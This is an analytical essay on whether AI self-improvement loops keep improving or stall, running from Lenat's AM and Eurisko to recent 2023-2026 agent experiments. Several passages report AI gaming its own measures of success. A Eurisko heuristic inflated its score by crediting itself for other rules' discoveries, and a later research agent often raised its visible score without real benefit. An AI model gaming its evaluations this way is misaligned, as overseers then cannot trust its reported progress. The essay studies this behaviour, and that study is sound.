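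Each concept had about twenty slots to fill in, such as examples, generalisations and conjectures, so AM began with about 2,000 small tasks. It worked first on the tasks it had the most good reasons to do, using whichever heuristics were relevant. A heuristic could fill in a slot, add a task or define a new concept.

In one early task, AM looked for examples of equal sets by comparing random pairs. Almost none were equal, which triggered the heuristic about strict tests. AM's test for equality took an element from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated. Lenat (1983) explains in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that AM dropped the check. The new test repeatedly removed any one element from each set and succeeded if both sets became empty at the same time. This happens whenever the sets have the same number of elements, so AM had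 arrived at the idea of counting.

Another heuristic was to study the inputs that give an operation an extreme result. When AM applied it to the operation that lists a number's divisors, it picked out the numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. In its longest run, which took one hour of computing time, AM defined 200 new concepts, about half of which Lenat considered reasonable. It also found that every number has a unique set of prime factors and came up with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

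This did renew the supply of ideas, because each new concept made others possible. A program that knew only about sets could not have had prime numbers on its list.

### Why AM slowed down

AM's concepts changed as it worked, but its heuristics stayed the same. To work on a concept, it used the heuristics attached to that concept or to the more general concepts behind it. Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, had no heuristics of their own. AM had defined them using primes, which it had defined using divisors, and so on back through multiplication and addition to the union of sets, the first concept in the chain with any heuristics. Lenat says AM therefore lacked what people would call common sense about arithmetic. It defined the class of numbers that are both odd and even, and it found that only one set of three primes follows the pattern 3, 5, 7, without understanding why.

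A falling success rate is enough to stop a process like this. Suppose each good concept leads to four new definitions. If half of them are good, the multiplication factor k is 2 and the supply of good concepts grows. If only a fifth are good, k is 0.8 and the supply dies out.

Lenat also gave AM a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, and it soon collapsed in the same way. When he added heuristics written specially for geometry, they delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, so a person would have had to keep supplying new ones.

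Lenat's later paper *EURISKO* gives a different explanation. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp and made new concepts by altering these programs. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to one useful definition often produced another. As AM built concepts on top of concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to such long definitions rarely produced anything useful. The number of possible definitions grows very quickly with length. With a hundred concepts to choose from, there are a million with three terms and 10^40 with twenty.

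The two explanations suggest different remedies. AM needed new heuristics if it lacked guidance, but if its definitions had become too long, it needed a new language that made them short again. Lenat came to think the most promising options were a new language or regular help from a human expert. The machine-learning researcher Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and then failed. He had a point, since someone could have kept AM's heuristics and shortened its definitions, or kept the definitions and added heuristics, to see which change kept it going.

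### A program that writes its own rules

Having AM explore heuristics the way it had explored mathematics proved much harder than expected, according to Lenat and Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. This remedy had seemed easy at first because AM had already discovered mathematical concepts.

Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, and some of these parts were more than a page of Lisp. Changes to code this long almost always produced useless rules. Lenat began this work in 1976 but didn't consider changing the representation until 1979. He then split each heuristic into dozens of small slots for different kinds of condition and action. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same simple changes began to produce good heuristics again. Eurisko could also add new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

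Lenat describes how Eurisko learned from a mistake. One heuristic was to generalise any rule that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to such a rule by changing an "and" in the rule's conditions to an "or". The new version appeared relevant far more often but was useful no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tracked how well these rules worked, and the one against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent.

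AM could add to its stock of mathematical concepts, but unlike Eurisko, it had no way to get better at choosing which changes to make.

### What Eurisko achieved

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design and battle fleets of warships. A fleet could have up to a hundred ships, each with about fifty features to choose. Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. It varied the design, simulated battles, and wrote rules to explain why one fleet had beaten another. It also changed the value it gave each part of the design. For example, it cut the value of energy guns from 500 to 100 after finding that armour against them was easy to provide, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*.

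Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In a typical battle against twenty large ships, it lost fifteen ships in the first exchange and destroyed five. By the time the enemy had one ship left, it still had 46. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament, and the organisers changed the rules. It won again in 1982 with very fast ships that had no armour. Many of its old designs were now useless, but one of its general rules, that the best choice is usually nearly extreme, still worked and quickly led to a new kind of ship. This is the best evidence that a heuristic Eurisko had written could lead to new ideas after the situation changed.

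Lenat checked the program's work about every twelve hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gives himself 60% of the credit for the win. Much of what Eurisko found was also specific to the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left 100 after the first hit, still enough to run the ship.

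Eurisko also designed three-dimensional computer chips. About one in 500 of its plausible candidates was interesting. The work took roughly ten times the 1,300 hours of computing time it spent on Traveller, and produced useful devices and a few useful heuristics.

### Why Eurisko ran down

Eurisko had a separate list of tasks for Traveller. The list grew shorter as the program ran out of things to try, and after some days Eurisko merged the remaining tasks into its general list for games. AM, by contrast, still had many ideas when most of them had stopped being good.

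In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand over 500 hours. It kept 200 of these as interesting, including eleven valuable new heuristics, or about one every 45 hours, and seven useful new kinds of slot. Lenat says none of the new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory was powerful. He suggests that mathematicians may have left little to find in such elementary subjects, or that he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The first explanation isn't enough, because a powerful heuristic would have helped Eurisko even if mathematicians had known it for centuries.

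Eurisko made the least progress on its own program. It occasionally improved its code by replacing a slow test with a faster one. But when it modified the code that controlled what it did next, it always introduced a bug. Lenat blames Eurisko's poor understanding of programming and of how learning works. He also notes that random changes to any large, carefully built program usually break it.

Eurisko's measure of success was also unreliable. One new heuristic's score quickly reached 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Anyone counting successful ideas would have taken this heuristic as strong evidence that Eurisko was finding good new ideas again. Lenat eventually had to prevent Eurisko from modifying some of its own code.

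Eurisko could add slots to its representation, but Lenat had the project's most important new idea when he worked out, after several years of failure, that heuristics needed slots at all. In the terms of the simple model, he moved the program across a gap, and it then found many of the improvements on the other side.

Lenat's later work gave another reason for such stalls. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* argues that a program needs to know a great deal about the world to perform complex tasks well, and that it must be able to fall back on general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects when it meets the unexpected. If that is right, Eurisko's basic method may have been sound, but the program knew too little to keep using it.

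Other researchers did little to check these results. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, complains that Lenat never released the source code and that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed what the program did. There was at least one partial check. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes work leading to Cyrano, a new version of Eurisko built at MIT, which also got from set theory to numbers. This doesn't confirm the wins at Traveller. Haase observes that AM's early promise did not lead to a generation of automated super-mathematicians.

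### Is there a level above which learning has no ceiling?

After AM, Eurisko and similar programs, many AI researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall agrees that the experiments up to then supported this view. Programs that learned from experience did so only within an area their designers had chosen, and the more general programs "learned" only when people reprogrammed them.

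There is also a theoretical argument for a limit. Anything that learns from a limited number of examples has to make assumptions about what it hasn't seen. Stronger assumptions let it learn faster, but they restrict what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck. A system that learns fast enough to be useful may therefore always have a limit.

Hall asks whether this applies to every possible system or only to those below a certain level. He draws a comparison with computers, which are universal once they have a few basic abilities. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, there might be a level of learning ability above which a program can keep improving itself forever. Hall calls this universality too.

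Universality isn't the same as human-level intelligence. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI should be able to build another like itself, but that doesn't mean either could build anything better. Speed is different from both. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast on machines of the same price, so it could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But he thinks chimpanzees would never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked on it, so extra speed would not help a mind below the threshold.

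One of Hall's arguments for universality comes from evolution. Like AM, evolution builds new structures on top of old ones, which increases the number of possible changes. It should therefore have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall concludes that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable, and that programmers might be able to copy it. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that every such search must end. But life on Earth consisted of single cells for well over a billion years, so even a search that never ends can stall for a very long time.

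He also compares modern humans with Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours but whose technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He infers that our ancestors acquired a general ability to learn that Neanderthals lacked. The evidence for this is thin. Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared, and population size or language could also affect how fast technology changes.

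Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most convincing. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, but science as a whole has no obvious limit. When one theory stops being productive, somebody eventually proposes another, often against the field's prevailing opinion, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. If a machine can match one scientist, many machines could match the community. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

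He suspects that the average person falls just short of the threshold. He suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. He admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally.

The argument about science depends on scientists having different assumptions, so that the community can try many of them until one fits. Copies of a single AI would lack most of this variety. To get the benefit Hall describes, developers would need systems with substantially different training or methods, or a reliable way to make copies of one system think differently.

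Universality wouldn't rule out a stall either. It means that a system can eventually find the next improvement, but sets no limit on how long that takes. Science has continued for centuries, and some of its problems have been open for most of that time. Hall himself expected slower progress than other writers did, because he thought a community of AIs at the level of research scientists would have to exist first. He also expected a delay because he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well.

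### Methods that people can extend

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers gives a different argument for expecting further improvements, based on the method people use to produce an AI rather than the ideas the AI has. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming and machine learning probably qualify, since a programmer can revise a program or train it for longer. Human reproduction does not, because parents have no easy way to improve it to produce more intelligent children. If people build a human-level AI by an extendible method, somebody should soon be able to build a better one.

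Like Good's argument, Chalmers's supports one more improvement better than it supports a long series, because a method can be easy to extend a few times and then very hard to extend further. Lenat extended AM's method when he built Eurisko, but it took him years, and Eurisko also ran out of new ideas. Chalmers's argument also leaves open who thinks of each extension. If a person always does, the AI has not renewed its own list of ideas.

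In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list advantages that a human-level AI would have because it is software, such as being able to run on more hardware, think faster, copy itself and edit its own code. Of these, running on more hardware and changing its design by editing its code are the most likely to bring new kinds of ideas, because they can change what the system can understand as well as how much work it does.

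### Research ideas from language models

Language models have far more knowledge than Eurisko had, including most of what people have published about AI. If AM and Eurisko stalled mainly because they had too little knowledge, language models should have many more ideas for improving themselves.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several research topics. Only about 200 ideas per topic were distinct. The share of new ideas also fell as the model went on, so asking it for thousands more would have added very little. Models have improved so much since then that the figure of 200 is now only of historical interest. But the experiment shows that a language model keeps giving answers after it runs out of ideas, so someone has to compare the answers to see that it is repeating itself.

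Expert reviewers in the same study rated the model's best ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested how well such ideas worked in practice. In it, 43 researchers each spent more than a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or a model. When reviewers saw the finished projects, their scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared. Ratings of novelty are therefore weak evidence of renewal, because an idea can be novel but useless, like AM's class of numbers that are both odd and even.

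More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested much stronger systems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they show that an AI can carry out research ideas and still be unable to produce research that experts accept. A self-improvement loop that depended on these agents for good new directions could stall even if they were excellent programmers.

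Anthropic has more encouraging evidence from asking several generations of its Claude models to speed up the same piece of AI training code. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and the later Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The later model must therefore have found gains that the earlier one missed.

This looks like renewal, although Opus 4 might have found some of the same gains with many more attempts. Running it for much longer would help show whether it could. If its gains levelled off at around threefold, the later model's extra gains would almost certainly depend on ideas that Opus 4 could not find.

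Engineers already know many ways to speed up training code, and a more capable model may simply be better at recognising when to use them. Its list of ideas would still grow, because techniques it couldn't use before would become new options. But we would learn little from this about what happens once a model has learnt to use everything that engineers know. AM's early progress had a similar weakness as evidence, since it consisted almost entirely of mathematics that people had discovered long before.

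The task also measures only half of the loop. It shows that a more capable model can find more improvements, but Opus 4 did not become Mythos Preview by speeding up this code. Anthropic's researchers built the later model using many ideas of their own. To learn whether a system can renew its own list of ideas, researchers have to apply its improvements to the system and test whether it then finds more.

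## Do present self-improvement loops keep improving?

Since 2023, researchers have built AI agents that change themselves, test the result and build on whatever worked, sometimes for dozens of rounds. In nearly all of these experiments, the agent changes its scaffold, but the language model that produces the changes stays the same. A plateau therefore shows the limit of the ideas one model can generate, but is little evidence of whether new ideas would appear if the loop also produced a better model.

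Suppose a model can think of twenty changes that would work, and each attempt produces one of them at random. After twenty attempts it has found about 13 different ones, after forty about 17, and after sixty about 19. The model still produces ideas as easily as it did at the start, but most of them are now repeats. A better model might think of thirty changes, and the same loop would start improving again.

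*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) formalizes this argument. If an agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, its gains must fade. They can continue only if the set grows, and even then they may not. A new scaffold can enlarge the set without changing the model, so an agent with a fixed model will eventually stop improving, but its gains may not shrink steadily before then.

Levelling off is also weak evidence by itself, partly because a percentage score can't rise above 100%. The same paper finds that gains level off across 401 production sessions with current AI tools and across 9,395 sessions from before AI, but it does not establish the cause.

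### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In an early experiment of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, 2023) wrote a short program called an improver. It asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. They had the improver improve its own code, then had the new version do the same, and so on. They measured each version by how well it improved a program for finding a hidden rule in noisy data.

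Average scores rose over three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver from the fourth round of the GPT-4 experiment also beat the original on five other problems. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The difference between the models resembles von Neumann's critical level, with growth above it and decay below, but three models and a few rounds are too little evidence to show where such a level might be.

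*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar loop for 80 rounds, starting with a simple coding agent that could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each round, an agent studied the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The underlying model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The best agent at the end solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

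A human engineer would recognise most of the changes. The agents learnt to edit single lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best attempt. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

In a control experiment, the original agent proposed every change, so no improvement could help find the next. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is good evidence that a better scaffold can let the same model find further improvements.

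### Why some loops keep their failures

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code. It is more likely to modify agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.

An archive helps because some improvements depend on changes that lower the score at first. Suppose one change lowers an agent's score by three points but makes possible a second change that raises it by ten. A loop that keeps only its best version discards the first change and never reaches the second. In the SWE-bench run, two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but later versions outscored everything before them.

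Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop without an archive, so that it always built on the latest version that still worked. A bad change then made every later improvement harder, and the results were worse. This comparison shows that building on bad changes hurts later progress, but not that an archive is better than returning to the best version each time.

Later systems select agents differently or let them change more of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges groups of related agents rather than only individual scores, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Hyperagents, according to *Dalek* (2026), lets the agent edit the procedure for proposing changes too. This could help if a loop has used up the ideas its original procedure can produce.

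*Dalek* also reports that when researchers allowed equal feedback and computing power, automatic changes to the scaffold didn't consistently beat giving an agent more computing power at the time of use. This is a reason for caution about all these systems, because if the original agent could have reached the same score with more attempts, the loop may have found nothing new.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

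In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by giving every version of their agent the same budget for each task. The agent does machine-learning research and related programming. Over eight days, their system, AIDE², tried 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven. The agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749.

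The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. A rising best score can be misleading because luck alone produces one. If all 100 grades were random draws from the same distribution, about four of the 99 after the first would set a new record. This run had seven successful rewrites, but two other complete runs of AIDE² accepted only two and four.

The gains were real, since the final agent beat the original on four other benchmarks and matched or beat the human-built one. But the number of accepted rewrites is little evidence of whether each rewrite made the next easier to find.

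Much of the improvement seems to have come from using the budget better. The original agent put its whole history into each prompt, while the final one used short summaries. The final agent's prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, which left money for more attempts.

On a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in its selection tests, the improved agent found the same kind of change in all three runs. The original agent and the human-built agent each found something comparable in at most one run. If a newer agent always finds an idea that an older one finds only sometimes, it has become more reliable, which is useful, but it hasn't renewed its supply of ideas.

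The agent being improved also proposed none of its own rewrites. The human-built agent proposed them all using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agent being improved ran on Gemini 3 Flash. To test whether the improved agent would be better at proposing rewrites, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put the version from step 47 in charge of three new runs and the human-built agent in charge of three more. All six runs started from the same point and lasted 50 steps.

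The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

This seems to conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an improving agent did better than a fixed one. The agents' starting points may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues began with an agent that could barely edit a file, so better tools let it carry out ideas it could already have had. Weco's agent started with good tools. If this explanation is right, improving the scaffold helps a model find further improvements for a while, and then helps much less.

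### Most of the gain comes first

The largest gain usually comes at the beginning. *The Trinity* (2026) describes four rounds of changes to an agent that works with several kinds of media, again with a fixed model. The agent's average score rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on 28 training benchmarks and from 42.1 to 64.1 on 18 benchmarks it had not trained on. The first round accounts for over 70% of both gains. Each of the other three rounds added about three points on the training benchmarks and two on the others, so progress had slowed considerably but hadn't stopped.

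In a newsletter's account, *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack*, another system gained 7.3 points over ten rounds, from 69.7% to 77.0% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the shape of the curve. It asked five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to improve an agent based on a much smaller model. Each had 24 hours, four graphics processors and a small budget for help from another model, and could rewrite the agent's scaffold, retrain the small model, or both. GPT-6 Astra did best, raising the agent's average score from 1.1% to 31.2%, compared with 37.4% for a ready-trained version of the small model with a good scaffold.

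The first version a researcher tested typically delivered about three quarters of the run's total gain. In 25 of the 28 runs that improved the agent and passed a check for cheating, the first step was the largest. In runs with at least five versions, the share of versions that set a new record fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the later work. In the longest run, GPT-6 Astra tested 16 versions, and after quick early gains only two more beat the previous best. Both times, it had revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to suit the new scaffold.

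Part of this pattern comes from where the agents started. On the software tasks, for example, the small model couldn't produce commands in the required format. Fixing that raises the score at once, and no remaining problem is as damaging. We should therefore expect any competent researcher who starts with a broken system to make a large improvement first and small ones afterwards.

Some of the AI researchers also failed to learn from their results. On the command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-max retrained the small model and saw no improvement. It concluded that it needed more data, made a larger training set and trained again. GPT-6 Astra dropped retraining after one comparison showed that it lowered the score. Qwen had other options but kept returning to the one that had failed, so its stall had little to do with running out of ideas. The two still finished with nearly the same score on those tasks,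 so Astra's better judgement saved effort but didn't lead to a better agent.

### Plateaus that ended

*RSIBench-Data* (2026) tested agents that design training data for a model and revise it after seeing the results. In 10 of 24 settings, no later attempt beat the first. In 23 settings, the agents continued after reaching their best score, and in 18 of those their last attempt scored lower.

A run that is stopped too early can be mistaken for one that has stalled. In one run on problems from a mathematics competition, Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 15% on eight valid attempts in a row, then jumped to 55%.

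Agents can sometimes end a plateau by changing how they search. The agent in *Organon* (2026) can revise its own methods while working on scientific and programming problems. On one geometry problem, it made no progress for 35 attempts, until it began to base the computing time for each new attempt on the time used by the earlier attempt it was extending. On another problem, it was stuck for 41 attempts, until it showed each of its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions. A 20-attempt plateau ended after the agent stopped concentrating on its leading solution and combined that solution with others.

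These cases fit the simple model, in which a different search method can cross some gaps. The timing alone doesn't prove that the new methods were responsible, because a long enough search will sometimes succeed anyway. But in seven of the runs, the agent improved on the starting program only after it changed its method.

The final agent in Srikanth and colleagues' experiment has a similar method built in. Every five steps, it takes its best solution so far and develops it using a different strategy. This keeps what has worked while giving the search a chance to leave a dead end. The underlying model still has to produce a strategy that works, so switching strategies can't help once the agent has tried all the ones the model can produce.

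### Improving the code that trains a model

Better scaffolds leave the model unchanged, but two well-known projects improved the code used to train models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to alter programs, scores the results automatically and keeps the best. Philipp Schmid's overview, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that AlphaEvolve made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster.

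AlphaEvolve therefore helped train the models that supply its ideas, but only by saving time. If the routine takes up a twentieth of a training run, making it 23% faster shortens the run by about 1%. As with the compiler that compiles itself, finishing sooner doesn't give Gemini any new ideas. Google could use the saved computing power for a larger model that might produce some, but its engineers would have to decide to build it.

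The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a simpler loop in 2026 on nanochat, his project for training a small language model. Srikanth and colleagues describe his method as repeatedly editing one program and keeping each edit that improves a test score. Schmid says that about 700 experiments produced about 20 useful changes, which together cut the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

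That is a saving of 11%, or a little over half a percent for each change. This looks more like Hanson's city, where many small details matter, than Yudkowsky's rare and powerful insights. The loop also can't feed back into itself, because a separate coding agent supplied the ideas and the model it helped to train is far too weak to suggest any. According to Schmid, the company Prime Intellect later extended the same loop to 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline. A loop like this can therefore be worth running for a long time even if the agent never gets better at it.

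### When the source of ideas improves

*RSI-Env* (2026) includes a case much closer to full recursive self-improvement. An agent first revised its own scaffold, which raised its score on a factual quiz from 82% to 85%. The revised agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its own model on them, and the score rose to 88%.

Here the improved system did find another improvement, which changed the model that supplies the ideas. But the sequence ends before the retrained model has looked for further improvements, so it doesn't test whether retraining renews the supply of ideas. Doing better on a factual quiz also doesn't make a model better at research. *RSI-Env* also reports that gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on others.

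Replacing one model with another makes it easier to study the effect of a better source of ideas. Xiao and colleagues gave five AI researchers the same task. Kimi K3 raised the average score by 7 points, Claude Opus 5 by 23 and GPT-6 Astra by 30. An individual's project, *research loops*, compared two OpenAI models in the same loop and found that the newer one, GPT-5.5, proposed more effective changes than GPT-5.3-Codex. Like Anthropic's comparison of Claude models on training code, these results suggest that a more capable model usually produces more good ideas.

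However, the newsletter describes a paper that found a difference of at most 3.1 points between scaffold changes written by stronger and weaker models. The benefit depended far more on which model used the scaffold. *RSI-Env* also found that stronger outside models didn't consistently produce better improvements. These results may differ from those of Xiao and colleagues because Xiao's team let their researchers decide more, including whether to retrain the model at all, which gave better researchers more opportunity to outperform the others.

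GPT-6 Astra's gains also slowed after its first success. Better models reached a higher level before progress flattened, but it flattened in every run. People built all the stronger models in these comparisons. To keep improving, a loop would have to build such models itself, quickly enough to make up for the slowdown within each run.

A better model may also make old ideas more useful. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had developed and ran it with the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the original scaffold, the new model scored 19.0%, slightly less than the old model's 20%. With the improved scaffold, it scored 59.5%, compared with the old model's 50%. An improvement that seems hardly worth making for one model may therefore be useful for a more capable one.

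A change can also create new room for improvement by undoing an earlier gain. In one of GPT-6 Astra's runs, retraining the small model helped it solve five more tasks than before. After a change to the scaffold, the retrained model solved four fewer than the untrained one, because it had learnt habits that suited the old scaffold. Training it again on new examples let it solve four more than the untrained model. Each change gave the researcher something new to try, but part of what it gained only replaced what it had lost. A count of successful improvements would include these recovered gains along with the new ones.

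### Training a model on its own output

A loop can also try to improve a model by training it on its own output. Zelikman and colleagues mention an earlier method, STaR, which keeps a model's reasoning only if it leads to the right answer, then trains the model on it. Models trained this way could solve harder problems. Zhang and colleagues point to the 2017 programs that became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Both methods check the model's results against something outside it, an answer key for STaR and the rules of the game for the chess and Go programs.

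Self-improvement is much harder without a reliable way to test the results. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his dissertation on self-improving AI, calls verification "the real gap" in an interview with Der Spiegel (Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). He says the loop may stop after its first round if an AI can't tell whether its work is any good.

As good changes become rarer, a self-improvement loop may start making the system worse, even if its test for accepting changes is as accurate as before. Suppose a loop tries 1,000 changes, of which 50 would help. Its test passes all the good ones and 10% of the rest, so it accepts 50 good changes and 95 bad ones. If a good change adds 2 points and a bad one subtracts 0.3, the system gains about 70 points. Later, only 10 in 1,000 changes would help. The same test then accepts 10 good changes and 99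 bad ones, and the system loses about 10 points.

Srikanth and colleagues describe this danger in their own loop, where a rewrite that scores well by luck becomes the basis for later rewrites, and a single mistake can misdirect the search. They reduced the risk of cheating by hiding the tests that decide which version to keep. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of cases in which the agent raised its visible score without a matching real benefit fell from 55% to 32% during the run. Eurisko, whose rules could gain credit for other rules' discoveries, had no such protection.

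Without an answer key, a model can compare its own answers and train on the most common one. This works well if the model is usually right. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer from 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time. But if it is right 40% of the time, the majority answer is right only about 2% of the time, and training on it teaches the model to be wrong more consistently. Majority voting also can't identify a good idea that the model rarely produces, which is the kind most needed to restart improvement.

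Training a model on its own output can also make that output less varied. If the model uses an approach in 1% of its answers, a random sample of 48 answers has a 62% chance of not including it. Training on that sample makes the model less likely to use the approach again, and after a few rounds the model may no longer use it at all.

CoEvoBench shows that training can narrow the settings in which a model does well, although the researchers trained their models mostly on examples rather than by repeated self-training. The retrained models averaged 19.8% with scaffolds the researchers had designed, but 2.6% with a different, standard scaffold. The ready-trained version of the small model did better with the standard scaffold than with the researchers' scaffolds.

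The most common explanation for a limit on improvement is the starting model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues say that the abilities of its underlying model limit what the Darwin Gödel Machine can achieve. Adding more copies of a model doesn't necessarily help. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* found that agents from one model family tended to fail on the same problems, with a majority failing on 23 of 55 tasks.

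Still, researchers can mistake a limit of their training methods for a limit of the model. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their experiment with an even smaller model, none of the five AI researchers got it above 10% on the software tasks. A ready-trained version of the same model, with a good scaffold, scored 37%, so the model could learn far more than the AI researchers knew how to teach it.

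All of these loops depend on tasks that a computer can score. Success on such tasks is limited evidence about research in general, as noted in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two unpublished projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave to AI agents.

The table separates the model that supplies ideas from its scaffold, because several loops improve only the scaffold.

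| Experiment | What improved | Did the source of ideas change? | Rounds or attempts | Gain | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | An improver program | Scaffold only | 3 rounds | Scores rose with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models | Still improving with GPT-4 at the end |
| Zhang and colleagues | A coding agent's scaffold | Scaffold only | 80 rounds | 20% to 50% | Run ended; effect of a longer run unknown |
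| Srikanth and colleagues | A research agent's scaffold | No, except in the ignition test | 99 rewrites | 0.703 to 0.778 | Last success at step 85 |
| *The Trinity* | An agent's scaffold | Model fixed | 4 rounds | 39.1 to 73.2 | Over 70% of the gain in round 1; small gains continued |
| Xiao and colleagues | Another agent's scaffold and model | No | 24 hours; up to 16 versions | 1.1% to 31.2% for the best researcher | About three quarters of the gain in the first version |
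| *RSIBench-Data* | Training data for a model | No | Several attempts in each of 24 settings | Later attempts beat the first in 14 settings | Usually finished below the best score |
| AlphaEvolve, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* | Code for training Gemini | Faster training, but no new abilities shown | One reported improvement | One routine 23% faster | No repeated loop reported |
| Karpathy's nanochat, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* | Code for training a small model | No | About 700 experiments | 2.02 to 1.80 hours | About 20 useful changes; no feedback to the agent |
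| *RSI-Env* | An agent's own scaffold, then its model | Yes | 2 steps | 82% to 85% to 88% | Ended before the retrained model's next improvement |

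## How a stall would shape progress, and how to recognise one

Most of these experiments lasted days or weeks, but a stall at an AI company could last months or years. During that time, the company would keep buying chips and its researchers would keep having ideas. The effect on AI progress would depend on what the AI lacks and whether people supply it.

### Four paths

On the simplest path, an AI makes one jump and then levels off. This happens if its list contains good improvements that lead to few others, so that k is well below 1. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. Once the robot has picked all the apples it can reach, a second robot of the same height is no use. A low ceiling on performance has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues point out that perfecting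 a piece of code that runs at 50% efficiency would only double its speed.

A single jump can still be valuable. Suppose a company's software doubles in efficiency every year, and an AI triples it at once but never contributes again. The company then stays about 19 months ahead of where it would have been.

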